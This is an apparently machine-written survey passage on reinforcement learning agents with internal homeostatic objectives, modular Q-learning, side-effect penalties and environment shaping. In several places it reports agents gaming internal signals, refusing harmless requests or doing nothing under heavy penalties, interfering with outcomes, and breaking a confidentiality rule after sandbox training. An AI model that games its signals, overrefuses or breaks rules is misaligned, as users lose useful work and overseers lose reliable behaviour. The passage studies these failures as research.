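With K = 2 and T = 8, it aims two units too high. In their simulation, an agent with ordinary food settled at its setpoint, while an agent with tastier food of the same nutritional value ate more and settled above it. A task reward can have the same effect. If the parcel robot earned a bonus for every top-up, it would keep its battery too full. Defining reward as drive reduction therefore doesn't determine how an agent should weigh stability against a separate task.

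### One network or one module per need

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of learning to satisfy four needs. The agent moved around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It could see its four internal variables and the resources in the three-by-three area around it. Each variable rose when the agent stood on the matching resource and fell by 0.004 at every step. The variables started at 0.5 and had setpoints of 5. The agent had a single run of 30,000 steps to learn.

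One version of the agent used a single neural network, with a reward based on all four needs. The modular version had four smaller networks, each with a reward based on one need. The two versions had the same total number of adjustable parameters. Each of the four networks gave every move a Q-value, its estimate of the return after that move. The agent added the four values for each move and chose the move with the highest total, apart from occasional random moves.

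The researchers varied how long the agents explored at random at the start. The single network kept its variables closer to their setpoints as this period grew, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did about equally well regardless of the period's length. Even with almost no random exploration, it matched or beat the best single networks. It also reached stable levels sooner, while the single network first overshot its setpoints.

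Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module helps the others explore. When the water module has the most influence, for example, it draws the agent towards water, and the food module learns about places it would not have led the agent to. The 2022 experiments did not test this hypothesis separately. The later journal version, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports further analysis that supports it, and also attributes more efficient representations to the modules. In that study, modular agents coped better with changing environments and a growing number of needs.

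These advantages come from learning. A round trip between the four resources takes about 40 steps, and each variable falls by 0.16 in that time. If each resource follows an ordinary bell curve, one step on its richest square restores about the same amount. An agent that knows the route can therefore keep all four variables close to their setpoints, and the needs hardly conflict. If the resources were much further apart, no arrangement of modules could keep every variable at its setpoint.

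In another test, halfway through the run, the researchers fixed the fourth variable at 20, far outside the range the agents had experienced. The modular agent kept the other three variables stable, but the single network did not and showed no clear recovery.

Part of this difference may come from the agents' different rewards. The single network's drive was the square root of the sum of the four deviations, each raised to the fourth power, while each module's drive was its own deviation squared. If the other variables are at their setpoints, correcting a deviation of 1 earns a reward of 1 in both versions. With the fourth variable stuck 15 units too high, the same correction still earns a module 1 but earns the single network only about 0.002, leaving it almost no incentive to look after the other three needs. Training the single network on the sum of the modules' rewards would show how much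 of the modular agent's advantage comes from its structure.

### How adding separate estimates can go wrong

A Q-value depends on what the agent will do after the current action. Modules can calculate it in two ways, and the choice matters when the agent adds their estimates. This choice is the central problem in Q-decomposition, which Russell and Zimdars introduced in 2003.

Suppose the parcel robot stands between a charger and a customer. Charging earns 10 for a battery module and delivering earns 10 for a delivery module. Either action ends the run. The robot can also wait, which earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, each module might calculate its Q-values as if it alone would choose all later actions:

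| | Charge | Deliver | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery module | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Delivery module | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 18 |

Each module values waiting at 9, assuming the robot will next take the action that module rates highest. The robot can't take both actions, so it can't earn the total of 18. But waiting has the highest total, so the robot waits, faces the same choice again, and never earns any reward.

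The problem disappears if each module estimates the return from what the robot actually does next. While the robot keeps waiting, both modules learn that waiting is worth 0. The totals for charging and delivering are still 10, so the robot switches to one of them, say charging. Waiting is then worth 9 to the battery module and 0 to the delivery module, a total of 9, so the robot keeps charging, which is as good as any policy can be here.

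More generally, for any fixed policy, the expected return from a sum of rewards is the sum of the expected returns from each reward. If all the modules evaluate the policy the agent follows, their Q-values add up to the correct Q-value for the combined reward. Repeatedly switching to the actions with the highest totals then leads to the best joint policy, provided that the estimates are exact, the modules' rewards add up to the reward the designers want, and there are finitely many states and actions. A single learner with the combined reward could reach the same policy. The modules may make the values easier to learn, but they do not enlarge the achievable set.

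Dulberg and colleagues used standard deep Q-learning, in which each module estimates the value of an action as if that module will choose all later actions. Their agent still did well, perhaps because its discount factor, γ, was only 0.5. In the charger example, waiting looks best only if γ is above 0.5. The researchers chose 0.5 because it worked best for the single network. Bodily needs may also help break a deadlock, because a neglected need grows until its module outweighs the others.

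Adding Q-values also gives more influence to modules with larger rewards, much as adding rewards favours the one that varies most. All four needs in this experiment had the same scale, but designers who combine unlike objectives, such as battery care and parcel delivery, still have to decide how much each one counts. Liang and colleagues' PRISM, which adds the scores of separately trained sub-policies, needs weights for the same reason.

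### Dividing one task between modules

Modules can also share a single task. In *Separation of Concerns in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) give each module its own reward. As in the optimal reward problem, this reward can differ from the designers' objective as long as the resulting behaviour is good.

Their motivating example is a robot that has to collect n fruits from a ten-by-ten grid as quickly as possible. A single learner has to track the positions of the robot and every fruit, which gives 10²ⁿ⁺² possible states. If each fruit has its own module, each module tracks only the positions of the robot and that fruit, which gives 10,000 states per module. But the combined policy may not be the best. For example, always going to the nearest fruit is sensible but doesn't guarantee the shortest route. The researchers accept this because finding the shortest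 route is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is very hard to solve exactly for many fruits.

They tested the idea on Pac-Boy, a simplified version of *Ms. Pac-Man*. The player earns 1 point for each fruit and loses 10 points for bumping into a ghost. The full game has about 10²⁸ states, but each fruit module needed only 76 and each ghost module 5,776. The player took the action with the highest Q-value summed across the modules. This modular player came very close to the highest possible average score. Two deep Q-networks and a simpler learner that used the same features as the modules all scored considerably lower.

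The modular player's designers gave it some help by deciding in advance which facts each module needed. Its modules also used a discount factor of 0.4, compared with 0.9 for the other learners. Each module calculated its Q-values as if it alone controlled the player, which causes errors when the values are summed. The lower discount factor may have limited these errors by shortening the horizon.

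Values calculated this way don't change when the other modules change, so each module can settle on stable estimates if it sees everything relevant to its own reward. Modules that directly control different parts of a robot are harder to train together. Van Seijen and colleagues describe a robot whose body moves sideways while its arm shifts a basket to catch falling fruit. If the body's reward depends only on its own position, it can learn first and the arm can adapt to it. If the body is rewarded for a catch and the arm for lining up the basket, each changes the problem the other has to solve, so learning isn't guaranteed to settle.

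The researchers found that two modules could still cooperate without this guarantee. In the game *Catch*, a player moves a paddle to catch a falling ball. One module saw the whole screen and suggested a direction every two steps. The other controlled the paddle, saw only a small area around it, and received the game reward plus a bonus for following the suggestions. On the largest screen, a single network learned almost nothing in 800,000 actions, while the two modules learned the game in about 200,000.

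Performance depended heavily on the size of the bonus. With no bonus, the paddle module ignored the suggestions and missed distant balls. With a bonus of 2, it always followed them and often overshot, because the suggestions came too rarely for fine control. With a bonus of 0.1, it caught the ball almost every time. Splitting the task had created a new internal objective, following suggestions, which the designers had to balance against the game reward.

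### Separating what a robot does from how fast

In *SPEEDTUNING*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use two modules to make robots faster. Many robots learn by imitating people who operate them remotely, and remote operation is slow. A person can cut some tape and attach it to a box by hand in under five seconds, but needs over 15 to do it by remote control. Speeding up the whole task is risky because some steps, such as grasping the tag of a swinging tea bag, need careful timing.

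SpeedTuning leaves the imitation-trained policy unchanged and adds a second policy that chooses only the speed:

1. The task policy looks at the current situation and plans a short sequence of movements.
2. The speed policy looks at recent observations and picks a multiplier from a fixed list, such as 2 or 4.
3. The program compresses the planned movements to that speed and carries them out for a few steps before choosing a new multiplier.
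4. The speed policy learns from a reward for completing the task plus α × v^β, where v is the chosen speed and α and β are settings.

On three simulated and three real tasks with a two-armed robot, SpeedTuning worked more than 2.4 times as fast as the original policy. In the almond-pouring task, it sped through opening the lid and picking up the can, slowed down to pour, and finished in 200 time steps instead of 500. The researchers also ran the original policy at many constant speeds, and none matched SpeedTuning's combinations of speed and success rate.

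The constant speeds gave a worse trade-off than necessary because they made the robot hurry through delicate moments as well as easy ones. Choosing a speed for each moment allows more policies, some of which improve both speed and success. However, the separation does not remove the conflict, because the speed policy still has to trade off speed against success. When the researchers made the speed reward too strong, the robot failed more often. They tried SpeedTuning only 20 times on each real task, so small differences in success could be due to chance.

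The setting β shows how easily a reward for speed can go wrong. Suppose a run ends when the task is complete and would last L steps at normal speed. At a constant speed v it lasts L/v steps, so without discounting the total speed reward is

α × v^β × L/v = αL × v^(β−1)

With β = 1, this total is the same at every speed. With β = 2, doubling the speed doubles the reward. This may help explain why Yuan and colleagues got the best combination of speed and success with β = 2, although it doesn't explain why β = 3 led to a slower robot.

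### Making one agent's stability depend on another's

Designers can also change what an internal objective includes. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) asked when an agent concerned with its own stability would help another. In their simplest simulation, inspired by experiments on food sharing in monkeys, one agent has food and its partner does not. Each has either high or low energy. At every step, the agent with food can eat, which sets its own energy to high, or pass food to its partner, which sets the partner's energy to high. An agent with high energy that doesn't eat has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low, where it stays until it eats.

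The researchers compared four versions of the agent with food. One knew and cared only about its own energy. Another could also see its partner's energy. A third could not see it, but had half of its partner's drive added to its own:

D = D(own) + 0.5 × D(partner)

The fourth version could see its partner's energy and also shared its drive. Only the two versions with a shared drive learned to keep both agents alive. Seeing the partner's energy made no difference by itself.

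The benefit of sharing can be calculated from the drive, which is about 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy. If the agent with food has high energy and its partner has low energy, passing the food lowers the shared part of the drive by 1.47 (the coupling weight of 0.5 × 2.94). Passing also carries a 10 per cent risk that the agent's own drive will rise by 2.94, an expected rise of 0.29. Passing is therefore better over the next step, and would be for any coupling weight above 0.1. If both agents have low energy, eating lowers the drive by 2.94 and passing by only 1.47, so the agent with food eats first.

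A simulation ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row, but this did not give a selfish agent a reason to share. An agent whose energy is already high cannot gain from continuing, because later rewards can at best make up for later losses.

The coupling removes the conflict between helping and the agent's internal objective by changing the objective. The agent's options stay the same, and passing food still puts its own energy at risk. If *q* measured only the agent's own stability, helping would still lower it. Agents that shared the drive helped more efficiently when they could see their partner's energy. They then passed food mainly when the partner was low, whereas those that couldn't see it passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it.

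In a larger simulation, an agent had to carry food along a row of cells and infer its partner's energy from an outward expression, represented by five numbers. It learned to read these expressions by comparing its own expressions with its own energy. When agents shared the drive and used this reading, both partners survived for about 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average, compared with about 350 when agents only observed their partner. Surprisingly, both also survived for about 1,100 to 1,600 steps when the reading came from an untrained network with random settings, and Yoshida and Man don't have a full explanation for this. The result suggests that an agent can sometimes help its partner even with a very poor measure of what the partner needs, but designers could hardly rely on that.

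### Internal signals as targets

An agent with a shared drive responds to its reading of the partner's energy, not to the energy itself. In these simulations, feeding the partner was the only useful way to change the reading. A more capable agent might find a way to make its partner look well fed without feeding it, just as the parcel robot could improve its battery score with a faulty gauge.

*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026), a review of AI systems that monitor and regulate their own internal states, warns about this kind of failure. An agent that learns directly from signals such as uncertainty, safety margins or remaining energy may improve those signals while doing its task badly or harming the people it is supposed to help. Strong penalties for risk could also make it refuse harmless requests or give up too soon. An assistive robot that tries to preserve its own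 stability might avoid demanding work. The review has no experiments of its own, but it compares these dangers with known cases in which learning agents exploited a badly chosen reward.

Candia-Rivera proposes several safeguards, including limits on the internal signals, regular audits, and external rules that override those signals. The review also suggests subtracting a penalty for internal instability from the task reward, and argues that this may prevent task success from making up for severe instability. Subtraction alone can't guarantee this, because if the penalty is at most 10, the agent will accept the worst possible internal state for a task reward of 11. Ruling out that trade requires enforcing a minimum level of stability, which the review's full design includes as a hard constraint.

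Another safeguard is to keep the monitoring of internal states separate from the policy, so that the signals are less likely to become rewards. This is difficult to combine with homeostatic reinforcement learning, where changes in the internal variables are the reward. In a modular agent, each module's only objective is a single internal signal, so an error in that signal misdirects the whole module. The other modules can limit the damage only if they have enough influence to outvote it.

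## Can changing the environment remove the conflict?

Rearranging an agent's modules leaves its surroundings as they were, and the surroundings often decide how much one objective costs another.

### Shocks or food

In Thomas's example, an experimenter can use either shocks or food to train a rat to change compartments. The example comes from a standard experiment, the conditioned avoidance response test, in which shocks start shortly after a light comes on. The rat first learns that shocks follow the light, then learns to avoid them by changing compartments when it sees the light.

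Replacing the shocks with food involves no trade-off if task performance stays at least as high. Thomas's score can include what the rat does while learning, so it isn't enough for both procedures to work in the end. Suppose the shocks start five seconds after the light. A rat that crosses sooner avoids them all, so the shocks teach it to cross within five seconds. Food for crossing within five seconds rewards the same behaviour. If the feeder allowed ten seconds, the rat might learn to cross after eight. The rat also has to learn about as quickly from food as from shocks, and keep crossing when it isn't hungry.

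The benefit to the rat may be smaller than it looks, because a rat that has learned to avoid the shocks no longer gets any. After training, its experience differs only in the food and whatever fear the light still causes. Thomas also notes that experimenters who run avoidance tests usually want more than the movement itself. Someone studying how animals avoid harm can't replace the harm with food.

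Replacing the shocks with food changes the rat's incentives. Other changes add options, as extra chargers would for the parcel robot, and some only make good behaviour easier to learn. If a change stays in place during deployment, the agent only has to do well in the changed environment, but if designers use it only for training, the policy must still work after they remove it. Thomas suggests that designers could even replace the environment almost completely, as long as they can extract a policy that performs well in the original one.

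### The same penalty in different rooms

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, describe a robot that has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Each step costs 1, and pushing the box over a rug dirties it, which they count as a penalty of 5. Suppose the robot knows about the penalty and minimises the total cost. What it loses then depends on the room:

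- If the rug is off the shortest route, the robot loses nothing.
- If the way round the rug takes two extra steps, the robot goes round and loses 2 in task performance.
- If the way round takes eight extra steps, the robot pushes the box over the rug. It loses no task performance, but the penalty doesn't protect the rug either.
- If the rug covers the whole floor, the robot can't avoid it. A strict ban on dirtying the rug would mean that the box never arrives.

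Early experiments with learning agents found similar differences. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a video game for testing whether agents damage things they have no reason to touch. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and changes according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid, adding and removing living cells. It earns three points for each new cell in a blue target area and one for each red cell it removes. Green patterns earn it nothing, but many are fragile enough that a careless agent destroys them.

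Wainwright and Eckersley measure the damage by running each level with and without the agent, then comparing how often each square contains a given type of cell over 1,000 further steps. The side-effect score is the smallest amount of moving, adding and removing needed to turn one pattern of averages into the other. They keep this score for testing, because an agent trained on it might learn only to satisfy the test. In training they use a cruder penalty, which subtracts λ whenever a cell departs from its starting condition and adds λ back if the agent restores it.

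Early in training, agents with no penalty reduced their side effects by 30 to 50 per cent by learning to concentrate on their goals. After that, they kept improving at the task but became no safer. The penalty almost always reduced task performance, and large penalties led agents to do nothing.

Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports what happened when agents trained with many different penalties on three SafeLife tasks. The combined score was

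75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects

where length is the number of steps taken. When the task was to create patterns, agents got either a moderately high reward or few side effects, but never both. All of them had a combined score below zero, which is what an agent gets for standing still until time runs out.

Removing patterns was easier, and agents often got high rewards and positive combined scores. Small penalties had little effect on either objective. Once the penalty weight λ passed about 0.35, task performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell to almost nothing because the agents had stopped doing the task. In the third task, where agents only had to reach an exit, they did not learn at any penalty level to walk through patterns that repair themselves instead of fragile ones.

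These results overstate how much task performance must be lost. In the creation task, an agent that maximised the combined score would never score below zero, since it could stand still. In the removal task, agents trained with a certain range of penalties did worse at the task than agents with smaller penalties but were no safer, so the extra loss came from poor training or from a penalty that didn't match the side effects in the score. The agents in *SafeLife 1.0* were also small networks without memory, and a current agent might do much better in the same levels.

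### Keeping later tasks possible

The crude penalty also caused a new kind of damage by giving the agent an incentive to destroy spawners, which keep producing new cells at random in some SafeLife levels. The agent was penalized for every change from the starting condition, including these new cells.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, call this kind of behaviour interference, and their method is meant to prevent it. They start from the idea that side effects matter because we may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. If it breaks a vase on the way to its goal, nobody can later ask it to put flowers in the vase. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks within reach:

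extra reward in state s = β × D(s) × average over future tasks of E[γᴺ]

Each future task is to reach one particular state of the world, and N is the number of steps the agent would need to get there from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. β is the largest weight that still lets the agent complete its current task.

With γ = 0.9, a future task that is five steps away contributes 0.9⁵ = 0.59 to the average, and one that has become impossible contributes nothing. Breaking the vase rules out every future task that needs it intact, while stepping around it changes most distances by only a step or two.

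This reward on its own still leads to interference. In one test, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer who will eat it. Once the customer eats it, no future task can involve the sushi, so the agent earns more by taking the dish off the belt.

Krakovna and colleagues correct this with a baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The program computes the state the world would be in if the agent had followed the baseline from the start. In a world without chance events, a future task then counts for the smaller of its values from the agent's actual state and from the baseline state. If the agent saves the sushi and could reach it in two steps, the task's value is 0.81 from the actual state. It is 0 from the baseline state, where the customer has eaten the sushi, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in worlds without chance events, no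 policy earns more of the extra reward than the baseline does.

The table compares the method with a simpler reward for being able to return to the starting state. It shows the average number of unwanted events per run when the program calculated the rewards exactly.

| Small test world | No extra reward | Return to start | Future tasks | Future tasks with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt (interference) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
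| Vase on the shortest path | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Box that must move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two coins behind two boxes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The simpler reward fails in the last two worlds because the task itself makes it impossible to return to the start. Once the agent has lost that reward, it has no reason to avoid further damage. In all four worlds, the agents with the future-task reward still completed the task, at worst by a longer path. They lost little performance partly because each world had a way to reach the goal without a side effect.

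Calculating the values exactly is practical only in tiny worlds, and it ran out of memory in one with three coins and three boxes. In that world, a neural network that estimated the values reduced side effects from 3 to about 1 per run.

The choice of baseline matters too. Some earlier methods compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing only in the last step. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing also leads to a broken vase, so this comparison gives the agent no reason to close it. A baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start does give it a reason, because the agent would never have opened the door and the vase would be intact. Comparisons of this kind still need someone to define doing nothing, which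 is not always obvious for a machine already in motion.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applies a related method, attainable utility preservation, to SafeLife. The agent tries to preserve its ability to pursue a single auxiliary reward, because learning many auxiliary rewards would take far too much experience in worlds this large.

### Covering the rug

People can also leave the agent's reward alone and change the room. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's method, the robot knows nothing about side effects, and a person who does know about them adjusts the environment:

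1. The robot plans the best policy for its task and shows the person some sample runs.
2. The person estimates the side effects and picks the change with the largest benefit, which is the reduction in the side-effect penalty minus the cost of the change.
3. The robot plans again in the changed room. If its task performance falls by more than an agreed amount, the person undoes the change and tries another.

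Suppose the robot incurs a single penalty of 5 for crossing a rug that covers six squares. By the researchers' figures, covering the rug with a protective sheet costs 0.2 per square, and removing the rug costs 0.4 per square. The net benefit is 5 − (6 × 0.2) = 3.8 for the sheet and 5 − (6 × 0.4) = 2.6 for removal, so the person chooses the sheet.

The robot's best policy stays the same, and it loses no task performance, if the change affects only features of the room that the policy doesn't depend on. A sheet over the rug meets this condition if the box slides over it as easily as over the rug, but a barrier around the rug may not, because it can block the robot's route. Covering the rug or removing it from the room protects it whatever route the robot takes, while moving it aside protects it only if the robot keeps to its current route.

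In simulations on a 15-by-15 grid, the person needed at most five sample runs to find a change that prevented the side effects without altering the robot's policy. This worked even when the side effects were unavoidable in the original room. In effect, the sheet adds an option to the achievable set that keeps the old task performance and leaves the rug clean.

Some changes had a cost. In a second simulation, a car damaged itself and shook its passengers by driving fast over potholes. Filling the potholes cost 2 per hole and left the car's best policy unchanged, while lowering the speed limit cost 0.5 per hole but slowed the car down. Removing the conflict can therefore impose a cost on someone else, which neither *p* nor *q* includes. Of the people surveyed about a household robot, 74 per cent were willing to put down a protective sheet, and about two-thirds of those would pay $10 for it.

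### When the environment selects the agent

An environment also shapes behaviour by determining which agents people keep. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies this with a model of an agent that has to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. For example, an assistant asked for a confidential document can either send it or withhold it.

Many copies of the agent face the same situation at once. A share f takes the task action, and the rest take the conduct action. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for every copy. Each copy that took the rewarded action produces m copies for the next generation, and the others produce none.

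Suppose the environment rewards the task action with probability h. The population grows by a factor of mf when it does and m(1 − f) when it doesn't, so its long-run growth rate is

log m + h log f + (1 − h) log(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives h/f = (1 − h)/(1 − f), so f = h. The population grows fastest if it takes each action as often as the environment rewards that action. The table shows the results for h = 0.8 and m = 2.

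| Share taking the task action | Chance that one copy is right | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | × 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | × 1.21 |
| 95% | 77% | × 1.05 |
| 100% | 80% | dies out |

A single copy has the best chance of success if it always takes the task action. But if every copy does this, the whole population disappears the first time the environment rewards conduct, which happens after five generations on average. The copies all fail together because the environment rewards the same action for every copy. If it chose the rewarded action separately for each copy, the losses would average out, and always taking the task action would be best for the population too.

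Changing the environment changes which behaviour survives. In a sandbox, a test environment that rewards only task completion, h is 1 and the population that always takes the task action grows fastest. If people never reward the task action in some situation, h is 0 and the population that never takes it there grows fastest. In both cases, each copy still has to either send the document or withhold it, so it still can't satisfy both objectives.

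Brennan and colleagues then ask how well good conduct lasts when a learner moves from one environment to the other. Their learner counts which action the environment has rewarded in each situation. If the task action was rewarded in k of the n cases it has seen, it takes that action with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). After 100 cases in which people rewarded only conduct, it takes the task action, and so breaks the rule, about 1 per cent of the time. This rate rises to half after another 100 cases in the sandbox. But if someone checks one decision per sandbox case, they will more likely than not see a violation within the first 12 cases.

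Small neural networks gave similar results only if they kept training on their whole history. A network trained this way broke the rule 12 per cent of the time after about 21 sandbox cases per situation. A network trained only on the newest case broke the rule more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four cases per situation. Designers who use a sandbox to improve task performance may therefore need to keep mixing in cases that reward conduct.

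In this simplified model, agents can't ask for clarification, and a copy that makes one wrong choice leaves no successors. If unsuccessful copies could sometimes leave successors, the best mixture would generally be different. A high growth rate also doesn't imply good conduct, because the environment may reward the wrong things.

### Training in an easier world

Some changes to the environment help an agent learn without expanding what it can eventually do. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues, 2020) studied agents that learn in one continuous run, without being reset to a starting position. Such agents often get stuck in a corner and never find a reward.

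In one task, an agent has to pick up an axe and catch a deer. Adding tame deer that walk towards the agent makes training easier. As the agent catches these, only the wary ones remain, so the task becomes harder as the agent gets better. In another task, the agent combines lettuce and carrots into a salad, and the ingredients start out close by. Agents trained this way did better than agents given extra rewards for partial progress, which sometimes learned to collect those rewards instead of finishing the task.

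Random changes in the environment also helped. When ingredients stayed in place and there were no resets, agents solved none of the salad-making tests. They solved 70 per cent when ingredients kept appearing in new places, and 95 per cent when there were resets as well. The changes probably helped by bringing the agents into situations they would not have reached on their own. Too much change made planning hard, and the agents did worse again.

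Co-Reyes and colleagues always tested the agents in the original environment, without the tame deer or moving ingredients used in training, so the gains came from better learning. An easier training environment could likewise reduce how much task performance an agent loses by pursuing an internal objective, but only the part of that loss caused by imperfect training.

A policy can also do well in the altered environment and badly in the original. Suppose the designers train the two-state parcel robot in a building where running flat carries no penalty. With γ = 0.9, its best policy there is to deliver even when the battery is low, which gives an expected return of 8.77 starting from a high battery. In the original building, the same policy has an expected return of 5.07, compared with 6.90 for recharging when the battery is low.

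The box-pushing robot has the opposite problem. If its owner moves it from the room with the covered rug to one with a bare rug, it delivers the box as quickly as before but dirties the rug. Testing only its task performance in the new room would not reveal this.

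## Can the internal reward be raised without changing behaviour?

Covering a rug or adding a charger changes the robot's environment. Designers can instead use an interface that changes only the reward the robot receives. If the internal objective *q* is the amount of that reward, they can raise it as far as they like without affecting the task. But they can get the same increase by changing how they read the numbers in the robot's memory, which suggests that something is wrong with this choice of *q*.

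### Making the two scores agree

Suppose *p* and *q* are both discounted sums of reward over a fixed number of episodes. *p* sums the base reward, which the environment produces, with discount factor a. *q* sums the reward that the interface passes to the agent, with discount factor b. If a and b differ, the two scores can rank policies differently even when the interface alters nothing, because they weight later rewards differently.

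Thomas describes an interface that makes them equal. It counts the steps since the first reward of the episode, and after k steps it passes on

agent's reward = (a/b)ᵏ × base reward

*q* multiplies this by bᵏ, which gives aᵏ × base reward, the same term as in *p*, so the two scores are equal for every learning algorithm.

Using the interface to make the scores agree can make things worse. Suppose a = 0.9 and b = 0.99, and a robot earns a base reward of 1 on each of three steps. Without the interface, *p* is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and *q* is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97. The interface shrinks the second reward to 0.91 and the third to 0.83, so *q* falls to 2.71. The scores now agree only because *q* has dropped, and the robot delivers exactly what it did before.

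If the discount factors are swapped, the interface enlarges later rewards. After 100 steps it multiplies them by almost 13,800, so the construction needs a limit on episode length. A learner whose step sizes suit rewards of about 1 might also stop learning properly, and then both scores would fall.

Thomas calls two objectives aligned under an interface if any change of learning algorithm that raises one also raises the other. This definition compares algorithms under a fixed interface, so it doesn't help designers decide whether to switch interfaces. For example, suppose an interface shows the parcel robot the same picture and gives it the same reward at every step, and accepts only one action, which it converts to "recharge". No algorithm delivers any parcels, so *p* is the same for all of them. If *q* doesn't depend on the agent's memory, it is also the same for all of them, and the objectives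 are aligned even though the robot is useless, because no change of algorithm raises either one.

Alignment might still help if every interface designers could choose from guaranteed a decent level of both scores. Without that guarantee, they have to check the scores directly.

### A bonus at every step

A more direct way to raise *q* is for the interface to add a constant c to every reward. But this can change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches a customer's door, where the episode ends. It maximises its total reward by arriving as quickly as possible. If the interface adds 2 to each reward, the robot gets 1 for every step and maximises its total by never arriving.

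The bonus causes this problem because it stops when the episode ends. If the robot went on collecting it forever after arriving, there would be nothing to gain from delay. The interface can get the same effect by paying out all the later bonuses at once, in the final reward of the episode. Their discounted total is

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

With c = 2 and γ = 0.9, the final bonus is 20. The table shows the robot's return for a short route, a long route and endless wandering, assuming the final base reward is zero.

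| Steps before arrival | No bonus | 2 per step | 2 per step and 20 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4.10 | 4.10 | 15.90 |
| 10 | −6.51 | 6.51 | 13.49 |
| Never arrives | −10 | 10 | 10 |

With the final payment, each return is exactly 20 higher than it was without any bonus, so the short route is best again. (This is potential-based shaping with a constant potential of −c/(1 − γ) that goes to zero at the end.)

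The correction works only if the agent learns with the same discount factor that designers used to calculate the final reward. An agent with γ = 0.99 values an endless stream of 2s at 200, so a final reward of 20 would be too small to stop the robot from dawdling.

If every episode has the same length, the final payment is unnecessary, because all policies collect the same number of bonuses. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik points out that being able to shift rewards without changing behaviour makes it hard to say whether a simple learning agent is doing well or badly. In one of his examples, a simulated box learns to balance a pole. Its reward is 0 while the pole is nearly upright, −1 when the pole tilts, and −1,000 when it falls too far. The box never receives a positive reward, which makes its training sound cruel. Adding 1,000 to each reward changes them to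 1,000, 999 and 0. In trials of fixed length, the best policy is the same in both versions, even though only the first contains punishments.

### Cancelling the bonus

A correctly designed bonus doesn't change a perfect optimiser's behaviour, but it may change a real learner's. If the learner's value estimates start at zero and γ = 0.9, a bonus of 1 on every step raises the true values by 10, and the learner has to learn this increase before its estimates are useful. Larger rewards may also require smaller learning steps. The learner could therefore choose worse actions, and might lose more base reward than the bonus adds.

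Designers can guarantee a higher *q* by making the bonus so large that the smallest reward with it exceeds the largest possible return without it. Then *q* rises however badly the agent behaves, but the bonus does nothing to protect *p*.

Thomas therefore changes the agent as well. Whenever the agent is about to use a reward, it subtracts the bonus. Suppose a delivery earns 1 and c is 5:

1. The environment produces a reward of 1.
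2. The interface adds 5 and passes 6 to the agent.
3. The agent subtracts 5 and learns from a reward of 1.

The agent's estimates, TD errors and actions are the same as without the bonus, so *p* is also the same. But *q* counts the reward the agent received, which was 6.

The rise in *q* is easy to calculate. In an episode with N ordinary rewards and a final one, the bonuses add up to

c + γc + … + γᴺ⁻¹c + γᴺ × c/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ)

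The length of the episode drops out, because an episode that ends sooner brings the final payment sooner. Over n episodes,

new *q* = old *q* + c × n/(1 − γ)

With c = 1, γ = 0.9 and 100 episodes, *q* rises by 1,000. With c = 1,000 it rises by a million.

The robot still drives the same routes and learns the same things at the same speed, and the only difference is an addition that it immediately undoes. It is therefore not credible that this removes the trade-off completely, as the usual measures suggest. By those measures, designers can meet any floor on *q* without losing a parcel, so the shadow price is zero everywhere. If they maximise a weighted sum that gives *q* any positive weight, no system is best, because a larger bonus always produces a higher total.

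### The same bits, read differently

Thomas shows that designers can introduce the bonus without changing the machine at all. This answers the possible objection that the addition is real, and that when one circuit adds 5 and another subtracts it, the agent may be better off for having briefly held a 6 in its memory.

A computer stores a reward as a pattern of bits, and the pattern alone doesn't determine which number it stands for. In the slides, Thomas reads the eight bits 10100100 in three ways. They mean 164 as an ordinary binary number, −36 if the first bit is a minus sign, and 37 if the digits run from right to left.

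Suppose an encoding makes every pattern stand for a number one higher than usual. A register holding the pattern that normally means 1 now holds a 2, so the interface has "added" a bonus of 1 without changing the register. If the agent's next instruction multiplies the reward by a step size, we can describe the same circuit as reading a 2, subtracting 1 and then multiplying. The agent has then "subtracted" the bonus without any change to the hardware or the program.

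An ordinary robot with no bonus can therefore also be described as a robot with a bonus and an agent that cancels it. Every voltage in the machine is the same under both descriptions, but *q* differs by 1,000 over 100 episodes. In the slides, Thomas describes a hide-and-seek system that scores 7 under one description and 700 under the other.

If experience depends only on the machine's physical state, or only on what the machine computes, then reading its registers differently can't make the agent feel better, and the reward-based *q* measures the wrong thing. Someone who thinks one reading is the correct one can keep *q*, but has to say which reading that is.

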